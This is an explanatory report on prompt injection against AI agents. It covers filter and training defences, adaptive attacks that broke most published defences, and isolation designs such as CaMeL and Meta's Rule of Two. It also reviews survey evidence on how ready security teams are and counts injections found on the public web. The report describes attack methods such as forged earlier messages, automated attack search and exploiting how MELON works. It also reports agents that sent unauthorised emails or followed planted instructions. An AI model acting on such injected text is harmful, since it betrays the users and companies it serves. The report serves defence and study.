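*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) tested filters on subtler text, using 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in a single clause. One version falsely said that somebody had already authorised the assistant to reply, and the other only said that an automated reply would be fine. Two versions of Prompt Guard scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling them apart, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Part of the reason is that the filter receives only the email, which can't be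 checked against what the employee has authorised.

### Training a model to rank instructions

A model can compare an email with the user's request, so developers also train models to give the request priority over any orders in the email. In one common method, the developer collects cases in which a tool result contains a hostile order and pairs each case with two responses, one that finishes the user's task and one that obeys the order. Training then makes the model more likely to give the first kind of response and less likely to give the second. AgentDojo's fixed attacks reportedly succeeded 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 trained this way.

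Training a model against injected orders does not necessarily teach it what it is allowed to do. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian asked Llama 3.3 and SecAlign, which has had this training, only to summarise business emails. Llama sent replies to 54% of the emails that falsely claimed authorisation, and SecAlign to 88%. The rates were almost as high for neutral emails, at 50% and 85%. The test's system prompt probably contributed, because it told the assistant to send emails without asking whenever this was "appropriate".

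SecAlign and plain Llama both resisted 4,300 more conventional injections, without sending a single email. But when the researchers asked the models to warn the user about suspicious content, SecAlign flagged 55% of the injections and Llama flagged 90%. A company that relies on its assistant to report attacks could lose useful warnings by switching from Llama to SecAlign. The *PIPETTE* experiment suggested that the choice of training attacks matters too.

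### What happens when the attacker adapts?

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises against a specific defence until it works or the budget runs out. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used adaptive attacks on 12 published defences. The original papers for most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

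Their main attack on agents was an automated search. One model wrote several versions of a hostile text, and the program tried them on the defended agent. A second model scored each result from 1 to 10, and the first used the scores and the agent's responses to write better versions. The search could make up to 800 attempts in each of 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The table gives the results for agents running Gemini 2.5 Pro, except in the last row, where SecAlign is itself the model.

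| Defence | How it works | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 39% | 0% | 71% |
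| Model Armor | Filter | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 58% | 0% | 89% |
| Meta SecAlign | Training | 73% | 5% | 96% |

PIGuard resisted attacks best, but with it the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. The attacks were also quick. Successful searches against Gemini took a median of 13 to 46 attempts, depending on the defence.

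An attacker can exploit the details of how a defence works. MELON, for example, attributes an action to injected text if the agent takes the same action with and without the user's request. With this information, the attacking model wrote instructions that took effect only when the user's real request was present. Its success rate against MELON on Llama 3.3 rose from 76% to 95%.

The other four defences did no better. Of the two that protect against jailbreaks, RPO failed against 98% of attacks and Circuit Breakers against 100%. StruQ, which trains a model to separate instructions from data, failed in every case tested. Data Sentinel checks whether a model can still repeat a secret word after reading the suspect text. Nasr and colleagues bypassed it every time, although its designers had reported that it missed almost no attacks.

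The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and the participants beat every challenge. People and the automated search both attacked the same 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, the best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%, and the participants together succeeded in 100%.

These attackers had more information than a stranger sending an email would. The search had access to each filter's confidence score, and the competitors could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls. A real attacker could get much of this by practising on a downloaded filter or on their own account with the same product, but could not easily learn a company's private settings. The models also date from 2025, and even among them GPT-5 Mini resisted better than the others. The fixed attack never worked on it, while the adaptive search succeeded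 75% of the time without a defence and between 47% and 81% of the time with one. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would have raised these rates.

### Why a low success rate can still be too high

An attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once. If attempts are independent and each has probability *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A 1% chance per attempt therefore becomes about a 92% chance over 250 attempts, and halving the rate to 0.5% still leaves a 71% chance. The defender would have to cut the rate to about 0.02% to keep the overall chance below 5%.

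Real attempts are often not independent. VentureBeat took figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from its system card, the safety report that Anthropic published with the model in February 2026. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. If the attempts had been independent, a 17.8% success rate would have given a 98% chance of at least one success after 20 attempts.

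The likely explanation is that some targets are much easier than others. If an attack always works on one task in ten and never on the rest, its average success rate is 10%, and repeating it doesn't help. When success rates vary like this, putting the average into the formula overstates the effect of repetition. A defender can also limit repeated attempts by blocking a sender after the first few.

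The formula can err in the other direction if the attacker learns from each failure. After 100 failed attempts with the same email, a revised version might work at once, even though the original may never work. Attempts on 250 companies are also not independent if the companies all use the same assistant with the same settings, since an email that defeats one may well defeat them all.

### Designs that limit what the agent can do

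In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) assume that the model can be fooled. They argue that once an agent has read untrusted text, the software should make it impossible for that text to trigger any harmful action. They describe six ways to build agents on this principle.

| Pattern | What the software enforces | What an attacker might still do |
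|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. | Get it to pick the wrong action from the list, if the attacker writes the request |
| Plan then execute | The model chooses all its tool calls before it reads outside text. | Change the content of a permitted message |
| Map-reduce | A separate model with no tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no. | Make a document give the wrong answer about itself |
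| Dual model | One model uses tools but never reads untrusted text. Another reads it but has no tools. | Supply a false value, such as a wrong address |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program for the whole task before the software opens any untrusted data. | Corrupt the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer. | Influence the answer through the data that the software retrieves |

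The dual-model pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, must pass information between its two models without passing on an injection. Suppose an employee tells the mail assistant to reply to a supplier at the address given in an attachment. The model without tools finds the address, and ordinary software stores it under a label. The model with tools then issues a command to send a message to the address stored under that label. It never receives the address itself, so hostile text in the attachment can't inject instructions into it.

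CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, takes this further by having the model write a program. If an employee asks the model to send a colleague last quarter's sales figures, the program would find the sales report, have a model without tools extract the figures, and send them. The program fixes all three steps and the recipient before any model opens the report. Hostile text in the report could still falsify the figures, but it could not add a second message or redirect the first.

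Programs of this kind also make it easier to track where data came from. Luo and colleagues group CaMeL with methods that control the flow of information. These methods typically label each piece of data as trusted or untrusted, and the software checks the labels before it acts. The mail assistant's software could block the program from sending a confidential file to an address that came from an outsider's email.

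Nasr and colleagues did not attack CaMeL or similar designs, because the attack was bound to fail in most of their scenarios. The agent plans its actions before it sees the hostile text, so no wording can change the plan. This is a much stronger reason for confidence than a low measured rate of successful attacks, but it applies only to attacks that try to change the plan. Five of the researchers had also helped to design CaMeL, so an independent team could usefully attack the parts that the plan does not protect.

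### Which tasks do these designs give up?

An agent that plans everything in advance can't respond to what it finds. If a developer asks a coding agent to follow the setup instructions in a project's documentation, for example, the right actions depend on text the agent hasn't read yet. Wang and colleagues found that 34 of the 41 defences, including CaMeL, could not handle such tasks on their own. Most benchmarks contain few of these tasks, so their results understate how much isolation limits what an agent can do.

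To measure how much defences hinder agents, Wang and colleagues built a benchmark of tasks that depend on what the agent reads and ran it with GPT-4o-mini, an old model. Progent, which enforces rules about which tools an agent may use, almost eliminated attacks that tried to make the agent use a different tool, but the agent then completed fewer than 30% of ordinary tasks. Progent also did little to stop attacks that kept the same tool but changed the details, such as the account number in a payment. Task Shield, which uses a second model to check that each action serves the user's request, made the agent take three times as long.

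Deep research agents are especially hard to protect in this way because they must change direction as they read. Luo and colleagues note that a fixed plan can stop such an agent from sending an unauthorised email but can't protect its conclusions. In their experiment with an invented measure for comparing products, filters failed because the planted pages contained no instructions. Asking the agent to verify its sources reduced the attack's success but made the research worse. Labelling each claim with its source didn't harm the research, but an attacker could defeat the labelling by planting the claim on several sites.

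A developer can use different designs for different tasks. The mail assistant could use a fixed plan whenever the employee names the recipient and the file, and ask for approval when the next step depends on an email's contents. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues similarly recommend building agents for particular jobs, because they doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees with current models.

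### The Rule of Two and human approval

In October 2025 Meta proposed a simpler test, the Agents Rule of Two. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of three properties: it processes untrusted input, it can access private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should not act without supervision, such as a person's approval.

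The rule resembles Willison's three-part test but also covers harm other than theft. The mail assistant has all three properties. Its maker could comply by turning off the sending tool whenever the assistant has read outside mail, and turning it back on in a new session. The maker would also need to treat the assistant's notes like outside mail, since a planted note could carry the attacker's text into the new session.

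An agent with only two properties can still do harm. An agent that reads strangers' comments and posts public replies may have no private data, but an attacker could still make it publish lies under the company's name. The rule is a quick way to find the most dangerous combinations, but it gives much less protection than a design that limits each action.

Human approval is the usual safeguard when an agent needs all three properties. However, tired people may approve too much, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also note, and the agent may misidentify the action it is asking to take. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes attacks that forge data instead of giving orders. In one, a user asked Anthropic's browser agent, Claude in Chrome, to summarise customer reviews. The agent tried to click what it identified as a "Read More" button, but the click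 would have landed on "Buy Now". If an approval request described that click as "Read More", even a careful user would have no reason to refuse. The software should therefore describe the actual effect, such as the item and price for a purchase or the file and recipient when a file is sent.

### Will agents always fall for injections?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that mixing instructions with data is only part of the problem. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. The assistant should process the refund only if this is true, but the email may be identical either way, so looking for hidden orders won't help. The assistant has to judge whether the action is appropriate, and an attacker can invent a context that makes it seem so.

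The proof considers a genuine request and an attack that look exactly the same to the agent, even after it has made every check it can. The agent must therefore act with the same probability, *p*, in both cases, so it carries out the attack with probability *p* and blocks the genuine request with probability 1 − *p*. These add up to 1, so at least one must be 50% or more. Training cannot avoid this, because the agent has no information that would let it tell the cases apart.

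They also showed that current models are easy to mislead in this way. An attacking model wrote emails to an assistant running Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose user had not authorised it to send anything. In each of 150 scenarios, the attacker had three independent runs of up to 15 attempts. The original emails succeeded in 0.67% of scenarios, and the revised ones in 96.7%. The most common method was to quote a forged earlier message from the user. The same emails worked 63% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 93% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro.

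The 96.7% applies to an attacker who had read the assistant's system prompt, which told the assistant to act without asking. The attack also aimed only at an unauthorised reply. Leaking a file is usually more serious, and a model might be more careful about it.

The strongest objection to the paper's title is that the proof applies only when the true and false cases look the same. The mail assistant's software could tell them apart by looking for the quoted message in the employee's sent mail, or by confirming the refund in the company's approval system. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that a reliable check removes the problem, but reply that attackers can invent endless contexts and each check covers only some of them. But a company only needs to check the few claims that would authorise a harmful action, and it can refuse such actions when no check is available.

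Wrongly blocking a request also often does much less harm than carrying out an attack. Suppose one refund request in 1,000 is fraudulent and each fraud costs £20,000. Acting on every request would lose the company an average of £20 per request, while asking the head of department might take a minute. The proof still holds, but the company can choose which mistake to make. Staff who handle payments face the same uncertainty, and companies deal with it by requiring a second approval. An agent that needs approval is no longer fully autonomous, however, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian worry most about fully autonomous agents.

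Another of their experiments supports the case for explicit limits. An email from a colleague contained one request that the user had authorised and another that would send a message outside the company. GPT-5.4 wrongly sent the outside message in 34% of scenarios and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user said that outside messages needed approval, both rates fell to zero, and the rate for the older GPT-5.2 fell from 65% to 12%. Nobody was trying to defeat the limit in this experiment, so a company should still enforce it in software.

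Developers' own tests show that models are getting harder to hijack. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 resists prompt injections better than Sonnet 4.6, and that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an outside benchmark run by Gray Swan. According to Digital Applied (2026), the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 reports that adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic has released newer models since, and Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the latest system card in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

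A fivefold improvement matters, but an attacker who can keep trying may still succeed. If 0.41% is the rate per attempt, 250 independent attempts would have a 64% chance of at least one success. The figure also comes from coding tasks, and success rates can differ greatly between settings. Attacks on Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a restricted coding environment but often succeeded when it operated a computer through its screen. An assistant that handles refunds and approvals by email has to judge claims about who authorised what, so a score from coding tasks is weak evidence that it would recognise a forged approval.

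## How prepared are security teams, and what holds them back?

A company can restrict what the mail assistant does, but first someone has to find the flaw, and someone with the authority and time has to fix it. The best public evidence of how often flaws are found and fixed comes from Cobalt, which sells penetration tests (authorized attacks on a customer's systems) and records what its testers find and whether the customer fixes it. Surveys are more common, but they mostly measure how prepared people feel.

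### What companies fix

Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) analyses more than 16,500 penetration tests by Cobalt over five years, covering more than 2,700 organisations. Testers rated 32% of their findings in AI and language model applications as high risk, compared with 12% across all tests. Customers had fixed 38% of the high-risk AI findings, up from 21% a year earlier but still the lowest rate for any type of test. Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* (2026) puts the fix rate at 77% for APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data.

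The 32% figure is the share of findings in AI applications that are high-risk, so it doesn't show that these applications have nearly three times as many dangerous flaws as other products. An AI product with 3 high-risk flaws among 10 findings has a rate of 30%. An ordinary website with 6 among 50 has a rate of 12%, although it has twice as many dangerous flaws. Cobalt's customers also choose which products to test, and may choose the ones that worry them most.

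The gap between AI applications and APIs could be partly due to how long owners have had to fix the flaws testers found. Few companies were testing language model products five years ago, so owners of these products have probably had less time, on average. But this is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 40 points, because companies that fix a high-risk AI flaw typically do so within weeks.

The median time to fix a high-risk AI finding rose from 19 days in 2025 to 36 in 2026. Cobalt considers this a sign of progress because it believes companies fixed only the easy flaws in 2025 and have now started on harder ones, which may require a redesign or help from a supplier.

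This is possible because the median includes only fixed flaws. Suppose testers report 100 high-risk flaws each year. In the first year, the company fixes the 21 easiest, and the median fix, the 11th fastest, takes 19 days. In the second year, it fixes 21 similar flaws just as quickly, plus 17 harder ones that take months. The median of these 38 fixes lies between the 19th and 20th fastest, which are among the slowest of the easy ones. If those two took about 36 days each, the median has almost doubled, although no kind of flaw takes longer to fix.

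Cobalt's figures don't show that this is what happened. In 2026, customers fixed 38% of high-risk AI findings, including about 19% within 36 days. In 2025, they fixed between 10.5% and 21% within 36 days. So they may have been no better at fixing flaws in the first five weeks, with most of the improvement coming later. They could have been tackling harder flaws, or they could have been slower with all flaws but given up on fewer.

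A measure that includes unfixed flaws would be harder to misread. For software of all kinds, Cobalt (2026) uses a "half-life", the time an organisation takes to fix half of its high-risk findings. This half-life is 10 days for the top performers and 249 days for the slowest tenth. Customers as a group have fixed only 38% of high-risk AI findings, so they have not yet reached the halfway point for AI.

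### What security staff report

In a survey by ISACA, a professional association for auditors, security staff and related professions, only 12% of respondents said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly. Another 39% did not know whether their organisation had a documented process (ISACA, *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy*, 2026).

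ISACA also asked respondents how quickly they could halt an AI system because of a security incident. Of those surveyed, 56% did not know, 32% thought they could do it within an hour, and 7% said it would take longer. The respondents included auditors and privacy staff, who might not know how to stop a system even if its engineers could do so quickly. But the answers suggest that many organisations have not told staff what to do, which matters if one of them is the first to notice an attack.

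The same poll found some improvement. The share of organisations with a formal, comprehensive AI policy rose from 28% to 38% in a year, and the share that train all employees on AI rose from 22% to 33%.

Security staff seem to have become less confident. In 2025, 64% of respondents to Cobalt's survey said they were "well equipped to address all security implications of genAI". Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year* reports that 51% were confident of keeping up in 2026. The share who wanted a "strategic pause" to prepare their defences rose from 48% to 61%.

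The 2026 survey had 450 respondents. If the 2025 survey was of similar size, a fall of 13 points is probably too large to be chance, but a change in who answered could explain part of it. Cobalt described its 2025 respondents mainly as security leaders, while the 2026 group included leaders and practitioners, who do the hands-on work. The two groups can see the same organisation very differently. In 2026, 57% of senior executives said their organisation consistently met its deadlines for fixing flaws, compared with only 15% of practitioners.

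Other companies have asked about different parts of the problem. Cisco's *Relentless Defense* (2026) covers AI as one part of a company's defences, while Pentera (2026) concentrates on AI systems. TechInformed (2026) reports a survey published by the security company Check Point. Sygnia's *73% of CISOs Unprepared for the Next Big Cyber Attack* (2026) covers responses to attacks in general.

| Survey | Who answered | What they said |
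|---|---|---|
| Cisco, September 2026 | 8,000 security practitioners worldwide | 38% had comprehensive visibility of the AI tools in use |
| Pentera, December 2025 | 300 senior security executives at US companies with at least 3,000 employees | 1% were "very confident" of defending their AI systems, and 78% were "somewhat confident" but had gaps |
| Check Point, early 2026, reported by TechInformed | 1,042 security and IT professionals | 56% had no formal security testing for generative AI applications or tested only ad hoc |
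| Sygnia, 2026 | More than 600 senior security decision-makers | 73% were not fully ready for a major cyberattack of any kind |

### How much can the surveys prove?

"Prepared" means different things in these surveys. A company might be ready for ransomware but unable to stop a hijacked mail assistant, so Sygnia's 73% is weak evidence of how prepared companies are to protect AI systems. Darktrace's *The Threat Landscape* (2026) reports that 46% of respondents agreed they were not adequately prepared for "AI-powered threats". That question is about attackers who use AI, for example to write better phishing emails, and they could target a company that uses no AI itself.

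The term "incident" is just as vague. In Cobalt's 2026 survey, about a fifth of organisations reported a language model security incident in the past year, while 18% were unsure and 19% preferred not to say. In Cisco's 2025 survey, 86% reported AI-related incidents, also over one year. Check Point's figure was 54%, which included employees' unauthorised use of AI and phishing messages written with AI. Differences this large are probably due more to definitions than to security itself.

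Most of the organisations behind these figures profit when companies worry about security. Cobalt sells tests, Pentera sells software for running them, and Cisco and Check Point sell security products. ISACA, a professional association, also sells AI courses and certificates. This can affect what they ask and how they present the answers, though it doesn't make their numbers false. Cobalt's *Organizations Fix Less Than Half of All Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2025) states in its subheading that about two-thirds of security professionals "aren't ready" for generative AI, but reports in the text below that 64% said they were well equipped.

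Respondents can be inconsistent too. When Pentera let executives choose several answers about how they protected their AI systems, 75% said they relied on existing security tools and 33% said they had no technical controls. These add up to 108%, so at least 8% must have chosen both.

Surveys are still useful for some factual questions, such as whether a company has a written and tested shutdown process, because someone who works on the process should know the answer. Answers to "How confident are you?" are much harder to interpret, because an engineer who has just watched an attack succeed may be less confident than a colleague who has never tested anything.

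### The same questions in 2020

Security teams were already unprepared for attacks on AI before most of them had heard of prompt injection. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), all at Microsoft, interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations. Three government organisations did not give a satisfactory answer about their tools. Twenty-two of the other 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. The paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 of 28, which doesn't match its table.

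Only five of the 28 organisations had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst was more worried about phishing and malware and said that attacks on AI looked "futuristic". Ten of the organisations rented their machine learning from a cloud provider, and some interviewees expected the provider to handle security.

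The sample was small and left out start-ups, and 10 of the 28 were cybersecurity organisations, which are probably better prepared than most. The systems were also different from today's. Interviewees worried most about attackers tampering with training data, and none was running an agent that could send email. We therefore can't tell from the study whether the share of prepared companies has risen or fallen since.

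Kumar and colleagues listed what was missing, and some of those gaps have since closed. They wanted a searchable catalogue of attacks, which MITRE ATLAS now provides, and automated tests that developers could run whenever they changed their code, which tools such as promptfoo and RAMPART now offer. They also wanted better logs, response plans for attacks on AI, methods of investigation and reliable ways to repair a compromised model, and companies still struggle with all four.

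### What would a company do during an attack?

If an employee discovers that the mail assistant has sent a confidential file to a stranger, the company first has to stop further leaks. Somebody must decide whether to turn off the whole assistant or only part of it. Disabling the sending tool would let staff keep using summaries, but data could still leak in other ways, such as through images loaded from outside servers. Turning everything off is safer if nobody is sure how the file got out, but it is more disruptive, so the company should decide in advance who can order it.

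Next, the company has to find out how far the attack has spread, which security teams call the blast radius. Other employees may have received the same email. The attacker may also have any login keys the assistant holds for other services, so the company would need to cancel them. Kumar and colleagues warned that containment is difficult because machine learning systems are often closely connected to other software. For example, if the sales team's order system relies on the assistant to read purchase orders, shutting down the assistant would also stop the orders.

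The company also needs to preserve evidence before it cleans up. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues could not say which material investigators should collect, listing the model file, queries, training data and system logs among the candidates. A company that rents its model will not have the model file or the training data. For the mail assistant, the most useful evidence would be the full context at each step, the tool calls, the saved notes and the exact model version. If staff delete the hostile email and clear the assistant's memory before saving this evidence, they may never learn why it sent the file.

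Finally, the company has to remove anything the attacker left behind. Agents were unreliable at cleaning up their own memories in the *MemSecBench* experiments, so a person should compare the assistant's memory with a copy from before the attack. The company would then repeat the original attack to check that the fix works.

Many organisations doubt that they could do all this. In ISACA's poll (2026), only 43% of respondents had high confidence that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to its leaders or to regulators. A company can test its readiness better with a drill than with a survey. It could plant an invented file in the assistant's outgoing mail, tell only the person running the exercise, and time how long staff take to notice the file and cut off the sending tool.

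### Why do flaws stay unfixed?

Security chiefs most often blame a lack of skills and not knowing where their company uses AI. Several other causes are plausible, but the evidence mostly shows that these problems are common, not that they delay fixes.

#### The model belongs to somebody else

Cobalt's chief technology officer, Gunter Ollman, says the fix rate is low largely because the models themselves have flaws that security teams often can't fix. This is true of prompt injection in the sense that the mail assistant's owner can't retrain a rented model.

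Cobalt's own data suggest that this is only part of the explanation. Prompt injection makes up 37.6% of its AI findings, and Cobalt gives it a severity of 34.4%, apparently the share that testers rated high risk. If so, high-risk prompt injections make up 12.9% of all AI findings and about 40 of every 100 high-risk ones. Customers left about 62 of every 100 high-risk findings unfixed. Even if they fixed no prompt injections at all, at least 22 of those 62 were other kinds of flaw.

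Some of the other flaws may also lie in the model, but many do not. Another 10.2% of Cobalt's AI findings were cases where software used a model's output without checking it, and 4% were cases where a model had too much power to act. A company can usually correct both in its own code and settings. It can also limit the harm from a prompt injection without changing the model, for example by cutting off vulnerable models' access to data, as Ollman recommends. If testers still list the injection as open after such a change, the fix rate will understate what the company has done.

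#### Nobody is clearly responsible

In Pentera's survey, 56% of executives said several teams shared responsibility for AI security, while 20% said the security team alone was responsible. In ISACA's poll, 20% of respondents did not know who would be responsible if an AI system caused serious harm. Another 28% named the board or executives, 18% the head of technology and 13% the head of security.

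Sharing responsibility for the mail assistant can make sense, because it needs developers who understand its tools, administrators who control its permissions and security staff who can test it. Sharing becomes a problem when a tester reports that the assistant can send files to strangers and each team expects another to act. None of these surveys compared fix times at companies with one responsible team and companies with several, so they can't show how often this happens.

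Cisco has better evidence that coordination matters in security generally. It asked practitioners what would have made the biggest difference in their last incident, and six in ten named an organisational problem, such as disconnected teams, scattered data or missing skills, rather than a technical limitation. But the question covered incidents of every kind, and only about a third of those in the past year involved AI.

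#### Too few people have the skills

Pentera asked executives to choose their two biggest barriers to securing AI. Half chose a lack of expertise, 48% poor visibility of AI use, 36% a lack of dedicated tools and 30% unclear testing methods. Only 17% chose budget. The answer options did not cover suppliers' models, unclear responsibility or pressure to release products, so the results cannot show how these compare with the other barriers.

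In the same survey, 64% expected AI security to increase their spending without adding staff, so the money may not be going toward the problem executives describe. Training existing staff could fill some of the gap, but a new product won't help much if nobody knows how to test the company's agents.

Two other surveys point to a shortage of skills. Only 45% of respondents to Cisco's 2025 survey thought their organisation had the resources and expertise for a comprehensive AI security assessment. Pentera cites a 2025 study by ISC2, a professional association, in which 41% of 16,029 security practitioners named AI as the most pressing skill need.

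Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), who had no security product to sell, surveyed professionals for *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*. They found that professionals with a background in security were more concerned about attacks on machine learning, while a background in machine learning made no statistically significant difference. If this is generally true, the people who build AI products may be less likely to look for attacks than the people who defend them. But the study had only 12 participants, and neither of the results for a security background would be significant under a stricter threshold that accounts for the six tests the researchers ran.

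#### The logs don't explain what the agent did

A hijacked agent may take only actions that look normal. The mail assistant's log might show that it opened an email, searched for a file and sent a message, the same steps it takes when an employee asks it to answer a customer. To recognise the attack, an investigator has to see that the instruction to send the file came from the email, not the employee.

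Many companies don't have records this detailed. In Check Point's survey, 24% of respondents suspected an AI security incident but lacked the data to confirm it, and 44% could not trace where sensitive data went after it entered an AI system. These figures are fairly direct evidence that poor records hinder investigations, but weaker evidence that they slow down fixes, because penetration testers normally explain how to reproduce the flaws they report.

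Better tools are starting to appear. Townsend (2026), in *Cisco Open Sources Quarry to Catch AI Agent Attacks*, describes a free language for writing rules that detect attacks spread across a series of harmless-looking actions. A rule could raise an alert whenever the mail assistant reads an outsider's email, opens a confidential file and then writes to a new address. Kumar and colleagues made a similar proposal in 2020, that analysts share their detection rules in a common format. Such rules can work only if the company logs each of those actions.

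#### Companies test once and move on

Only a third of organisations conduct regular security assessments of their language model products, according to a January announcement by Cobalt (Business Wire, 2026). A single test soon goes out of date, and with no follow-up check scheduled, the company has no deadline for fixing the flaws.

Cobalt reports that, across all software, organisations with a continuous testing programme are 4.5 times more likely to fix critical findings within three days than those that test only occasionally or to meet a legal or customer requirement. Continuous testing could speed up fixes, but companies that pay for it probably also have more staff and more interested managers, so they would fix flaws faster anyway. Cobalt sells continuous testing, so it has a reason to prefer the first explanation.

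#### Managers want the product released

In 2025, 52% of the security leaders in Cobalt's survey said they faced pressure to support speed at the expense of security. A year later, 97% of respondents said their organisation was adding AI to its software and services. In Cisco's October 2025 survey, 83% of organisations planned to deploy agents, but only 31% felt fully equipped to control and secure them.

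These figures make it plausible that companies release AI products before they are ready. They don't show how much of the backlog of unfixed flaws comes from rushing, because nobody has compared fix rates at companies that hurried with rates at companies that waited. Work on new features leaves developers less time for repairs, but this is also true of ordinary software, where companies fix far more of the flaws that testers find.

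### Do well-run companies have fewer AI incidents?

Kroll, a consultancy that helps companies respond to cyberattacks, commissioned a survey of 1,000 security decision-makers in late 2025. Among organisations with very low security maturity, 89% reported an incident involving AI applications or models in the past two years, compared with 54% of those with very high maturity. Kroll concludes that strong security foundations make companies more resilient to attacks on AI.

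This is probably at least partly right. The ordinary faults in EchoLeak and AgentCorruption, such as overly broad permissions, are ones a careful security team looks for in any system. In Kroll's survey, 69% of very mature organisations had a central AI platform with security controls, compared with 39% of the least mature. A central platform makes it easier to know which agents exist and to limit what they can access.

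The survey can't establish the cause, though. A company may rate its own maturity lower because it has just had an embarrassing incident. A mature company might also leave out minor mistakes that another company would report as incidents. On the other hand, a company with poor logs will miss some attacks. If that is common among the least mature organisations, the real difference is larger than Kroll found.

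Cisco reports a similar pattern. It scored organisations on how much they protect, how quickly they respond and how well their teams work together, and placed the best 8% in a group it calls "Relentless Defenders". In this group, 86% had governance over their AI agents, compared with 37% of the other organisations, and 77% were confident of detecting a compromised agent, compared with 51%. Some of this difference follows from how Cisco chose the group, since good controls and visibility would raise an organisation's score and also make it more likely to have its agents under control.

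Even the best-prepared organisations in both surveys had a lot left to do. More than half of Kroll's most mature group reported an AI incident, and nearly a quarter of Cisco's top group were not confident that they would notice a hijacked agent.

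## Are attackers really ahead of defenders?

People who say that attackers are ahead usually combine two claims. The first is that researchers can break most of the AI systems they test. The public competitions and the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues support this claim well. The second is that criminals are breaking into such systems and causing harm. This claim needs separate evidence, because criminals may ignore a method that works if they have an easier one.

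Researchers can show that an attack works without anyone having used it against a real victim. Aim Labs demonstrated EchoLeak, for example, but Microsoft said it had not affected any customers. For an attacker to exploit this kind of flaw, hostile text has to reach an AI system, the system has to follow the instructions in it, and somebody has to be harmed. The largest studies of real attacks measure only how much hostile text has been placed where AI systems could read it.

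### What is planted on the public web?

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for indirect prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that copies 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. A program picked out pages containing phrases common in injections, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. Google then used its Gemini model to assess the intent of each suspicious passage and whether it fitted the rest of the page, and people reviewed the results. Matching phrases alone would not have worked, because most matches came from articles and research papers about prompt injection.

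Most of the real injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or instructions from site owners about how AI tools should treat their pages. One prank was an instruction for assistants to change their tone. Some owners asked AI summarisers to add useful context. Others told AI tools to stay away, and one sent them to a page that never finished loading. A few injections were meant to steal data, and others were meant to delete all the files on the user's computer. Google considered these attempts crude and thought most were experiments or pranks by individual site owners. It saw no significant use of the data-theft methods researchers had published in 2025.

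Google repeated the search on several snapshots of the archive and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. At that pace, the number would triple in a year. But Google did not publish the counts, and a rise from 25 to 33 would be much weaker evidence than a rise from 2,500 to 3,300. The snapshots also vary in size. One with 3 billion pages is 50% larger than one with 2 billion, so a larger snapshot could explain some or all of the rise unless Google adjusted for size.

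*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts the injections found on web pages. The team searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 snapshot for 3,963 telltale phrases. They added pages from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, and reviewed all the matches. About half were false alarms, which left 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

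Only the Common Crawl results can show how common injections are, because the researchers used the two search engines to look for pages with these phrases. In Common Crawl, about one page in 124,000 and one website in 87,000 had an injection. Site owners put 81% of these injections on their own sites. Most of the rest were in material that customers posted, such as job advertisements, and fewer than 2% were in comments and other contributions from visitors.

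The table shows the apparent aims of the injections from all three sources. Some injections had more than one aim, so the rows add up to more than the total.

| Apparent aim | Injections | Websites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop it from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Get a visitor to reveal that it is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
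| Replace its instructions, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or job candidate | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

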